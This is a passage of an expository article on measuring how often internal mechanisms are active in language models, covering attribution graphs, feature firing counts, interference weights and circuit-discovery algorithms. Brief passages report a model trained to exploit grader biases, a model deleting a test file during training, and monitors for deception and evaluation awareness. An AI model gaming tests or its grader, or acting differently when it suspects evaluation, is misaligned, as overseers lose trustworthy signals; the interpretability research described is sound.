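# Estimating how often a mechanism is active in a language model across prompts

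## What a traced prompt shows and what a frequency would add

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs internally. Much of this work on language models explains one output at a time. A researcher traces the internal activity that led to the model's answer to a prompt and describes the steps, for example "recall which state the city is in, then name that state's capital". A sequence of steps like this is called a mechanism. A trace can show that the model used a mechanism on one prompt, but not how often the model uses it. The model might go through the same steps on nearly every prompt of that kind, or on only a few others.

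### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words, word fragments or special characters) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes a reply by adding one token, then running again on the longer text. Almost all current language models are transformers, which hold a vector, or long list of numbers, for each input token and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. Attention heads move information between token positions, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks process information within a position, using many simple units called neurons. Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are the network's built-in parts, called components.

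Activation patching is the standard way to test whether a component matters. An activation is the value that an internal part of the model takes on a given input. The researcher replaces one activation with its value from another input, runs the rest of the model, and measures how the output changes. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) gives a simple example. Gemma-3-4B-it answered "Moscow" to a question about Russia's capital. The researchers then replaced the vector at the word "Russia" with the one the model had computed for "Japan" in an otherwise identical question. Doing this at any layer up to layer 21 changed the answer to "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, the answer stayed "Moscow" because later tokens already contained the relevant information from the country's name.

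With enough of these experiments, researchers can pick out a circuit, a subgraph of the model's parts that they think is responsible for a behaviour. They measure the circuit's faithfulness by disabling everything outside it and checking how much of the full model's behaviour remains. The result depends on how they disable those outside parts. One well-known circuit, which picks out the indirect object of a sentence, has a reported faithfulness of 87%. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, a set of verdicts on published circuit claims, ties that figure to one procedure, which replaces each outside activation with its average.

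### Features and attribution graphs

Individual neurons are hard to use for explaining a model because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual account is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept across many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network that is easier to interpret and use it to replace part of the model. A transcoder receives the same input as the model's MLP layers and learns to reproduce their output, with a penalty that keeps most of its units at zero at any moment. These units, called features, are learned directions in the model's activations, and each tends to respond to one kind of content, such as the word "capital" or passages about Texas.

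Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the version that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has used most. If $x^{\ell}$ is the model's vector at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{enc}\, x^{\ell})$$

where $W^{\ell}_{enc}$ is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. On any given token, then, a feature is either off or on with some strength, and roughly a hundred are on at once. This on-off character is what makes features tempting things to count.

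When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer test model with features, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add back the transcoder's errors as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run. This corrected version reproduces the original model's output exactly, but it is valid only for that prompt.

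An attribution graph is a map of this patched version. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, how active the source is, times the strength of the connection between the two. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so a pruning step removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. At the default settings it cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and gives up about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. A person then gathers the surviving features that seem to play the same role into groups, or supernodes.

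The patched version could produce the same token as the original model through different steps, so the graph provides hypotheses about the original model. Researchers can test these hypotheses by strengthening or weakening the features in the original model and checking whether the predicted effects follow.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains the most familiar example. It uses a transcoder with 30 million features to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model released in October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin" at a probability of 98%. It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in training.

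The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas, with some help from features for the word "state", activate a group of Texas features. In parallel, features for the word "capital" activate a group that pushes the model towards naming a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together raise the probability of "Austin", partly by acting on the output directly and partly through a "say Austin" group, which promotes that one token. The graph also has a shortcut edge from the Dallas features to "say Austin" that bypasses the Texas group.

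Lindsey and colleagues fixed these groupings before measuring the effects of any intervention, which guards against redrawing the groups to fit the results. They then inhibited each group in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and, in turn, "say Austin", but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other states' capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

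A sharper test was to replace Texas with another state, which should produce that state's capital if the answer passes through Texas. The researchers took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, suppressed the Texas features, and switched the California ones on. The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. Georgia features gave "Atlanta" at 78%. Places that are not U.S. states also worked, but they needed an injection four times as strong. Features for British Columbia gave "Victoria" (92%), those for China "Beijing" (66%), and those for the Byzantine Empire "Constantinople" (93%).

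This is good evidence that on this prompt the model has an internal step that represents the state, and that the rest of the computation uses it. It is much weaker evidence about how much the two-step route and the shortcut each contribute in an ordinary run, because an amplified California signal may outweigh whatever the shortcut contributes. The evidence also covers only a handful of closely related sentences in one model.

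### What the researchers claim for their cases

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as "existence proofs" and restrict their claims to the specific examples shown. They add that those examples probably contain further mechanisms they did not see. By their rough estimate, attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

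That quarter is the tool's success rate on prompts the researchers chose, not an estimate of how often any mechanism is active. A trace can fail because the mechanism was absent, the graph was too tangled to read, or the transcoder had no feature for the concept. In rhyming poems, for example, the same team found features for a planned rhyme word in about half the cases. In the others, they could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder had failed to capture the plan.

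The method tends to fail on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, obscure names, answers that copy an earlier word, and reasoning that stretches over several sentences. Short prompts on familiar subjects, such as the Dallas question, are therefore overrepresented among the successes. Lindsey and colleagues call their selection "a biased sample", and averaging over it would not give a frequency that holds for ordinary use of the model.

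*The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a later review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode, makes the point more generally by describing attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds two arbitrary numbers. According to the review, discoveries about general algorithms have often come from studying many related prompts together, and it proposes methods that would merge the graphs from many prompts automatically. It also reports the two-step path, again with shortcuts beside it, in Google's Gemma-2-2B on a reworded Dallas prompt. This replication is reassuring about the method but adds little to the count of prompts, since the review shows the graph for one such prompt and Lindsey and colleagues had examined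 only a handful of related ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Prevalence and the four choices behind it

What a single trace cannot supply is the mechanism's prevalence. Let $D$ be a distribution of prompts. Let $A$ be a detector, a rule that examines the model on a prompt $x$ and returns 1 if the mechanism is active and 0 if it is not. Prevalence is the probability that the detector returns 1 on a prompt drawn from $D$:

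$$\text{prevalence} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[A(x) = 1]$$

A researcher draws a sample of prompts, runs the detector on each, and takes the fraction for which it outputs 1. The researcher first has to choose the distribution of prompts, the unit to count, the detector, and a rule for when two prompts use the same mechanism. Each choice can greatly change the result.

How often a feature is active can only be stated for a specified kind of text. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained, as an experiment, to exploit supposed biases in the automatic grader used in its training. One feature represented the idea of those biases. It was active on all 100 short questions and statements in a test set when they were formatted as a dialogue between a human and an assistant, but on only 1 of the same 100 without that format.

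Two-step questions vary in the same way. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) measured how often models could combine two facts without writing out the middle step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% over the whole question set, 82.6% where the item linking the two facts was a country, and 6.7% where it was a year. The overall score mostly reflects how many questions of each type are in the set. These scores measure correct answers, not how often a mechanism is active, but a mechanism's frequency on the same questions would also depend on the mix of types.

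Filtering also changes the distribution. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it versions of the Dallas question for 46 U.S. cities and 51 cities elsewhere, and analysed only those it answered correctly, 25 for U.S. cities and 30 for the others. This removed more than two-fifths of the prompts, so any share computed on the rest describes only questions the model got right.

A frequency depends on what is counted and what makes up one trial. On the Dallas prompt, one could count the activity of the Texas features, the connection from Texas to "say Austin", or the entire path from Dallas through Texas to the answer. The path requires its features to be active, so it can't be present on more prompts than they are, and it may be present on far fewer. If a feature is active on one token of a fifty-token prompt, it counts as active on that prompt but on only 2% of its tokens. The prevalences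 of rival mechanisms need not add up to 100%, because one prompt can involve several of them, as the Dallas graph does with a two-step route and a shortcut.

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) was an early attempt to estimate the share of prompts on which a mechanism is active. It used a two-part test. For a prompt such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", it first checked whether the indirect description increased the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder, and then whether increasing that recall led the model to make better use of what it knew about him. For certain types of relation, more than 80% of prompts passed both parts. Averaged over all types, there was only moderate evidence that increasing recall led to better use of that knowledge.

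The retest by Zahedi and colleagues shows how far two reasonable detectors can disagree. One of their tools is a lens, which translates an internal vector into the words it most strongly promotes. At the last token of the U.S. questions, the state became readable before the capital in 92% of cases, as one would expect from a two-step route. For cities elsewhere, the capital became readable at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases, which looks more like a memorised shortcut. Yet when they swapped one country for another inside the model at the city's name, the answer changed to the new country's capital 98% of the time, compared with 92% for swaps of U.S. states. A detector based on the order in which the words become readable would therefore mark most of the world questions as shortcuts, while one based on swaps would mark nearly all of them as two-step. Both could be detecting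 a real route if the two routes run side by side, as they do in the Dallas graph.

Their experiments also show that information can be readable where the model doesn't use it. On the Dallas question, the lens finds "Texas" at the last token as well as at the city's name. Swapping in another state at the last token produced that state's capital for at most 8% of the U.S. pairs. A detector that only reads information would count this unused copy as a step in the computation.

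How common a mechanism appears to be depends on the rule for deciding whether two prompts share it. The model uses Texas features on the Dallas prompt and California features on the Oakland prompt. If sharing a mechanism requires using the same features, these two prompts do not match, and the prevalence of "the Dallas mechanism" is close to zero on any broad set of cities. If it requires only that some group of features represents the state and contributes to the answer, they match. Most readers would want the looser rule, but it requires judging which groups play the same role, and people can disagree about that.

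Requiring identical features can also miss shared steps. Transcoders often split one concept among several narrow features, so two prompts may go through the same steps using different ones. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the amount of sharing they can detect as a lower bound. A shared feature can be a false match too, because it may do different jobs on different prompts. For example, one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas. Only the "Texas" part of its meaning matters on the capital question, but the legal part might matter on a question about a Texan statute.

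Researchers have done this counting in three ways. Some run a large body of text through the model and record how often the relevant features activate. Others average over a dataset and keep the parts that score highly overall. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), for example, pools feature scores across several phrasings of one fact to reduce the noise of relying on a single prompt. Still others trace a separate graph for each prompt and count the graphs that contain the mechanism. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) did this for 100 two-step capital questions and found a group of features for the middle step in 97 of them.

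## Counting how often internal features fire

The least compute-intensive way to estimate prevalence is to run a large body of text through the model and measure the share of tokens on which a feature's activation exceeds a threshold. Researchers say the feature "fires" on those tokens and call the share its activation frequency.

This simple count needs only one pass of the model over the text, plus a little extra arithmetic to get the activation of every feature in the dictionary (the full set of learned features). Nobody has to pick prompts that suit the tool, interpret a graph or group features by hand, and the samples can be very large. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) used two million features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network like a transcoder except that it learns to reproduce the activations it receives. The paper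 counted firings over 16 million tokens and drew most of its test features from those that fired at least 20 times, or once per 800,000 tokens. A researcher tracing a few hundred short prompts would almost certainly never see the rarest of these features fire.

With this many tokens, sampling error is small. A feature that fires on 0.1% of 16 million tokens fires 16,000 times, and the standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is less than 1% of the estimate. The formula understates the error because it treats tokens as independent, even though a passage about Texas will set off the same feature repeatedly. More text still reduces this error.

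The count also gives an upper limit, without any tracing, on how often a mechanism that needs the feature can be active. This only works if the feature fires reliably when its concept is present, a property that Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) call sensitivity in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They point out that the usual way of studying a feature, looking at texts on which it fired, cannot reveal its sensitivity. To test it, they use language models to write new texts that resemble those examples and measure how reliably the feature fires on them.

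### Tokens, prompts and thresholds

Suppose a researcher runs a model on 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each. A feature's activation is above zero on 600 tokens, spread across 300 prompts. It is above 2 on 120 tokens, spread across 40 prompts.

| Threshold | Share of tokens | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 0.6% | 30% |
| Above 2 | 0.12% | 4% |

All four figures correctly describe the same feature on the same text, and the largest is 250 times the smallest.

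The share of prompts in which a feature fires also depends on prompt length, so a per-prompt figure means very little without it. If a feature fires independently on each token with probability $p$, it fires at least once in a prompt of $n$ tokens with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports an average activation frequency of 0.44% for features that reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary from a different random start. At that rate, a feature would fire at least once in 20% of 50-token prompts and 99% of 1,000-token prompts. Real firings cluster, so the true shares would be lower.

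The threshold matters because weak activations often have little to do with a feature's label. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 corresponds to the bridge at very high activations. But *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that Anthropic's automated rating scored the median text where the feature fires as irrelevant to the bridge. If every firing were counted, roughly half or more would therefore come from text about something else.

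Raising the threshold removes many of these false positives, along with some true positives. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), which uses features instead of words to sort documents by topic, counts a feature only when its activation is above the 80th percentile of its non-zero activations. This suits features whose activations differ in strength, and it works well for comparing documents. It cannot measure absolute prevalence, because the threshold is set so that a fifth of each feature's non-zero activations on the reference text will pass.

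A feature that responds to nouns will fire often in any corpus with many nouns. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) corrects for this by dividing how often features are active on a category of token by how common that category is. A value of 1 means the features fire on that category exactly as often as its frequency predicts. The correction makes corpora easier to compare, but someone must first choose the categories, and it is much easier to sort tokens by part of speech than by subject or intention.

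### Why firing is not use

A feature can fire while nothing later in the network depends on it, like the unused copy of "Texas" in the Gemma experiments by Zahedi and colleagues, so even a perfectly measured activation frequency would not give a mechanism's prevalence. One remedy is to trace a random subsample of the prompts and use the results to correct the activation count. Another is to count connections between features instead of the features themselves.

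Ameisen and colleagues start from the weights. Every feature has an encoder vector, the direction in the model's activations to which it responds, and decoder vectors, which it adds to later layers' vectors when it is active. In their transcoder a feature can add to every later layer. The virtual weight from a source feature $i$ to a target feature $j$ is

$$V_{ij} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell \in L_{ij}} W^{i,\ell}_{dec},\; W^{j}_{enc} \Big\rangle$$

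where $L_{ij}$ is the set of layers from the source up to the target, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. On any token, the source adds $a_i V_{ij}$ to the target's input along this direct path, where $a_i$ is the source's activation. The weight is the same on every prompt. In principle, then, a researcher could learn the model's general circuits from a table of virtual weights, without tracing any prompts.

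The problem is interference. A model has far more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles, and nearly every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight. For example, in a two-dimensional model, one feature might have the decoder (1, 0) and an unrelated feature the encoder (0.6, 0.8). Their virtual weight is 0.6, but if the two features never fire on the same token, this sizeable connection has no effect.

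Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced the problem in small artificial networks, such as one that squeezes 128 features into 16 dimensions. Useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones couldn't separate them. Real language models look similar. Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features from their 18-layer model and checked their connections against about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that never fired together. They call this suggestive, because a larger sample might contain cases where those features do.

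In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer that can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse.

### Weighting connections by co-activation

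Ameisen and colleagues' remedy is to combine the weights with a record of which features fire together. The derivation is short. On one token, the direct contribution of source $i$ to target $j$ is $a_i V_{ij}$. It matters only if the target is active, so they multiply by $\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)$, which is 1 when the target fires and 0 otherwise. Averaging over tokens gives the expected residual attribution, or ERA. Since $V_{ij}$ is constant, it comes out of the average:

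$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}$$

ERA treats a barely active target like a strongly active one, and weak activations are often the ones that do not fit a feature's label. The second version therefore weights each token by the target's activation $a_j$ and divides by the average of those weights. This is target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

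$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

The fraction is the source's average activation, with most weight on the tokens where the target is strongest.

In a made-up example of 1,000 tokens, a source feature fires on 40 tokens, always at strength 3, and a target feature fires on 10. The target has strength 5 on the 8 tokens where the source also fires, and strength 1 on the other 2. The virtual weight from source to target is 0.5.

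- ERA: $\frac{8 \times 3}{1000} \times 0.5 = 0.012$
- TWERA: $\frac{8 \times 5 \times 3}{8 \times 5 + 2 \times 1} \times 0.5 = \frac{120}{42} \times 0.5 \approx 1.43$

Another source also fires on 40 tokens at strength 3 and has a virtual weight of 2 to the same target, but it never fires at the same time as the target. Both of its corrected scores are therefore zero, even though it fires as often as the first source and its virtual weight is four times as large. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues applied TWERA to a feature that promotes names of games. The strongest raw connections included many unrelated concepts. After reweighting, many more of the top connections made sense, and an "Ultimate frisbee" feature remained among them.

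Both scores mix how often the connection is active with how strong it is, so neither is a frequency. In the example, the closest measure of prevalence is the share of tokens on which the source and target fire together, which is 0.8%. The source fires on 4% of tokens, so the simple count of how often it fires would overstate the use of this connection by at least a factor of five.

The scores also depend heavily on the co-activation data. If the researcher adds 1,000 tokens on which the target fires 10 times at strength 5 without the source, TWERA drops from 1.43 to about 0.65, although the model has not changed. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values, which therefore came mostly from co-activation. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that this limits TWERA's reliability as a weight-based method. Some dependence on the data is appropriate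 for prevalence, which always refers to a stated distribution. The more serious concern is that two features may fire together because something else activates both, which could produce a high score even if the connection between them contributes little.

Both scores miss inhibition when it fully suppresses the target. Suppose a feature has a virtual weight of −5 to the target and keeps it off on 100 tokens. The two never fire together, so both scores are zero, as they would be for a connection that does nothing. Inhibition matters in practice; in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features.

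Both formulas also leave out the information that attention heads move between token positions. In the Dallas sentence, for example, the city's name comes before the last token, so neither score measures how information about the city reaches the last token, which it must do to affect the answer.

Turner and colleagues found some support for the general approach when they estimated how much each virtual weight in their one-layer model changes the output. They treat ERA and TWERA as proxies for this effect. Ranking by effect moved "utions" far down the list and put "E" second. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the model's prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a final training error of about 3.33. But the model's 2.9 million parameters expand into roughly 331 million virtual weights, and nearly half of a random sample were helpful on average, so the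 filter leaves far too many connections to study one by one. The exact measurements also scale poorly to frontier models, so Turner and colleagues still see a use for proxies that need less compute. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) proposes a learned ranking that filtered interference more cleanly than the other methods tested, though only in a toy network based on the one from Olah and colleagues.

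### Ten thousand additions

All these counts rely on knowing what a feature responds to. Arithmetic is a rare case where researchers could check this on every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers between 0 and 99, and plotted each feature's activity on the full grid. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly and the 18-layer model answered 98.6% correctly, so counting over all prompts was almost the same as counting over only those the model got right.

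Restricting the analysis to features active on at least 10 of the prompts left few unrelated features to interfere, so most of the virtual weights made sense without co-activation weighting. Some features detect an operand, such as a number ending in 6. These activate "lookup table" features for pairs, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, which in turn activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Another lookup feature, for 7 and 8, activates the same sum feature.

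The lookup step exists because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step from the operands. Before its threshold, a feature's input is the sum of a separate contribution from each operand, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. A feature that fires on both 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore also fire on at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, whose sums are not 5.

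The grid revealed several wrong labels. The researchers had labelled a "6 plus 9" feature as one for sums ending in 5, based on examples in ordinary text and what came next in them. An ideal "6 plus 9" feature would fire on 100 or 200 of the grid's 10,000 prompts, depending on whether the order of the numbers matters, while exactly 1,000 prompts have sums ending in 5. Anyone who used the mislabelled feature to estimate how often sums end in 5 would get 1% or 2% instead of 10%.

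They also had trouble distinguishing features that respond only to a narrow set of inputs from features that seemed narrow because those inputs were common in the text. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse such errors must be among dozens of subtly different refusal features, where nobody can list all the inputs. This concern is fair and applies to almost every feature whose frequency would interest a safety researcher.

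### Measuring a share of effect instead

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues asked how much of one attention head's effect on ordinary text a single account could explain. They studied head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, using text from OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's web training data. In their account, earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, and the head attends back to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers favour "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely.

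To measure the account's reach, they first replaced the head's direct contribution with its average and recorded how far the model's predictions moved. Their measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They then tried a stripped-down head that could do little except copy suppression. It acted only on the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next, and could only lower the score of the token it attended to. With $\overline{D}_{MA}$ for the average divergence in the first test and $\overline{D}_{CSPA}$ for that in the second,

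$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{CSPA}}{\overline{D}_{MA}} = 76.9\%$$

On the 1% of cases where removing the head mattered most, the figure was 88.1%.

This is a strong result for a whole distribution of text, but 76.9% is a share of the head's total effect, not of tokens. Suppose removing a head shifts the predictions by 0.1 on one token and by 0.001 on each of 99 others. A mechanism that acts only on the first token would account for about half the total effect but be active on only 1% of tokens. McDougall and colleagues came closer to a count when they sampled from the 5% of completions on which the head had its greatest effect. Of the sampled completions, 80% met their three conditions for copy suppression. They do not claim to explain when, or how much, the mechanism is active in different contexts. Researchers have since extended this kind of averaging to many components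 at once to find whole circuits.

### How counts change with the dictionary

Features come from a trained dictionary, and a different dictionary for the same model will give different counts. Even the average activation frequency is partly a design choice. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) uses a dictionary of 32,768 features with an average of 128 active at a time, so the average frequency is 128/32,768, or 0.39%. With twice as many features and the same 128 active, it would be 0.20%, even though the model had not changed.

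Feature splitting, where one concept is divided among several narrow features, also tends to get worse in larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. They found none, and individual features seemed to cover fewer of the prompts as the dictionary grew. Counting how often any one of these features fires would therefore understate how often the model is about to write "during".

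Feature absorption is a related fault in which a narrow feature fires in place of a broader one that should fire. The broad feature may then mean something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". Those two cities come up often, so the feature's firing rate could be far below the true rate for U.S. cities even though its label still looks right.

One fix is to group related features into a supernode and count a token when any of them fires. The count then depends on which features are in the group, and Ameisen and colleagues say that grouping by hand is laborious and probably loses information.

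Rare features are the least reproducible. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that features which failed to reappear after retraining fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, less than half the rate of the stable ones. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared two types of dictionary on one layer of a small model, Pythia-70M, by measuring how often their features fired on the same tokens. Features with almost no counterpart in the other dictionary fired on a median of about 0.8% to 1.0% of tokens, and well-matched ones on 2.5% or more. Rare features overlap less by chance, which explains some of this gap, but someone studying a rare mechanism will still probably get a different estimate from a new dictionary.

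Goodfire argues for counting parts of the model's weights rather than parts of its activations. It argues that parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into these parts, should not suffer from feature splitting, because the method requires that any combination of unneeded parts can be removed. If the argument holds in large models, the counts would be steadier.

### What laboratories have counted in transcripts

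Developers mostly want to know about whole replies and conversations, which are awkward to study with token-level features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Der and colleagues averaged the model's vectors over a whole turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and trained a dictionary on the averages. Assistant turns in their held-out set averaged about 168 tokens (53.2 million tokens across 316,000 turns). For a turn of that length, a token-level dictionary with 128 active features per token gives about 21,500 activations, while the turn-level one gives about 128.

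The turn-level features also captured different information from the token-level ones. When the assistant wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the token-level features responded to digits and arithmetic, while the turn-level ones included a feature for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle. A language model judge rated the turn-level features as the better description of the whole turn 77% of the time. They were worse for identifying a particular turn among ten, at 74% against 95% for the token-level features. Turn-level counts therefore can't be obtained just by adding up token-level counts, because the two dictionaries contain different features.

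The most detailed published rates come from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's testing. Anthropic used SAE features there mainly to find worrying episodes. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, the company sampled transcripts during training and flagged those with activations in the 99th percentile for features such as deception. This rule is useful for choosing which transcripts to examine, but it largely determines in advance how many are flagged.

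To estimate how often the model internally treated a conversation as a test, whether or not it wrote this down, Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, a tool that describes an activation in ordinary language. Anthropic first removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation. It then applied the tool only at the colon after "Assistant" in each turn and graded the descriptions.

The same tool gives different rates depending on the unit counted. In simulated safety audits, 7.6% of turns showed awareness of being evaluated, written or unwritten, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. At least some unwritten awareness appeared in 28.7% of conversation branches (each conversation as the model sees it) and in most full audit transcripts. Anthropic suspects that the transcript figure is partly due to closing "debrief" conversations, which discuss evaluation openly.

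The setting mattered even more. In 465 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, only seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed unwritten awareness. Anthropic cautions that the rate could be higher in real uses with higher stakes.

The verbalizer agreed only weakly with a second detector, a probe that uses a single direction in the model's activations to separate prompts presented as tests from similar prompts without that framing. In one training episode, the model deleted a test file, and the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of tokens, but no SAE feature for awareness of a grader appeared. Anthropic suspects that its SAE dictionaries may have been too small to learn one. It did not test whether these thoughts about a grader affected what the model did.

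## Averaging component effects over a dataset

McDougall and colleagues averaged the effect of one attention head over ordinary text. Researchers can do the same for every connection in a model and keep the connections with the largest averages, which gives one circuit for a whole distribution of prompts. They then treat this circuit as the model's way of doing a task, and differences between prompts as variation around it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe this procedure as the common workflow of circuit studies and point out that researchers who use it assume the model processes every example of a task in the same way.

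If this assumption were exactly true, the mechanism's prevalence on the task would be 100% and counting would be unnecessary. But the workflow does not test the assumption, and its output would look much the same if the assumption were false.

### From a set of prompts to one circuit

GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) uses this behavior, known as the Greater-Than task, to explain how a circuit search works.

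The search treats the model as a graph. Attention heads and MLP blocks are the nodes, and an edge carries one component's output into the input of a later component. Every component adds its output to the same vectors, so it can feed directly into all the later layers, and even GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The researcher collects clean prompts that bring out the behaviour and writes a corrupted version of each that removes its cause. For Greater-Than, the starting year in the corrupted prompt ends in 01, so almost any two-digit number could follow.
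2. For each pair of prompts, the researcher scores every edge by its effect on the output. The output measure for Greater-Than is the probability of the numbers above 17 minus the probability of the rest.
3. The researcher averages each edge's scores over all the pairs.
4. The edges with the largest averages form the circuit.
5. The researcher tests the circuit on held-out prompts and adds edges until it reaches a target faithfulness, typically at least 80%.

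The exact score in step 2 comes from activation patching. Let $Y(x)$ be the output measure on the clean prompt $x$, and let $Y(x;\, e \leftarrow x')$ be the same measure when edge $e$ alone carries its value from the corrupted prompt $x'$. The score is

$$S_e(x, x') = Y(x;\, e \leftarrow x') - Y(x)$$

For step 5, Rai and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

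where $m(G)$ is the full model's output measure, $m(C)$ is the measure when every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the measure when all edges do. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit. The score can also go above 1 or below 0.

Step 3 discards the information needed to estimate a frequency. It replaces each edge's per-prompt scores with a single number, without recording which prompts that number came from.

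### How ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG score an edge

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, folds the scoring, averaging and selection into a single test. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it gives one incoming edge its corrupted value and measures how far the model's predictions move, using KL divergence averaged over the dataset. If $H$ is the graph that remains so far, ACDC removes edge $e$ for good when

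$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The algorithm is sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts, and in one experiment the result depended on the order in which it tested the edges.

ACDC averages the divergence over prompts, so it can easily miss a rare mechanism. Suppose that removing an edge adds 0.5 to the divergence on 2% of prompts and nothing on the others, so the average rises by 0.01. With a threshold of 0.02, ACDC discards this edge but keeps one whose removal adds 0.03 on every prompt.

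ACDC has to run the model again for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all edges at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure $L$ would change if an edge's activation changed slightly. EAP multiplies this rate by the full difference between the edge's clean and corrupted values:

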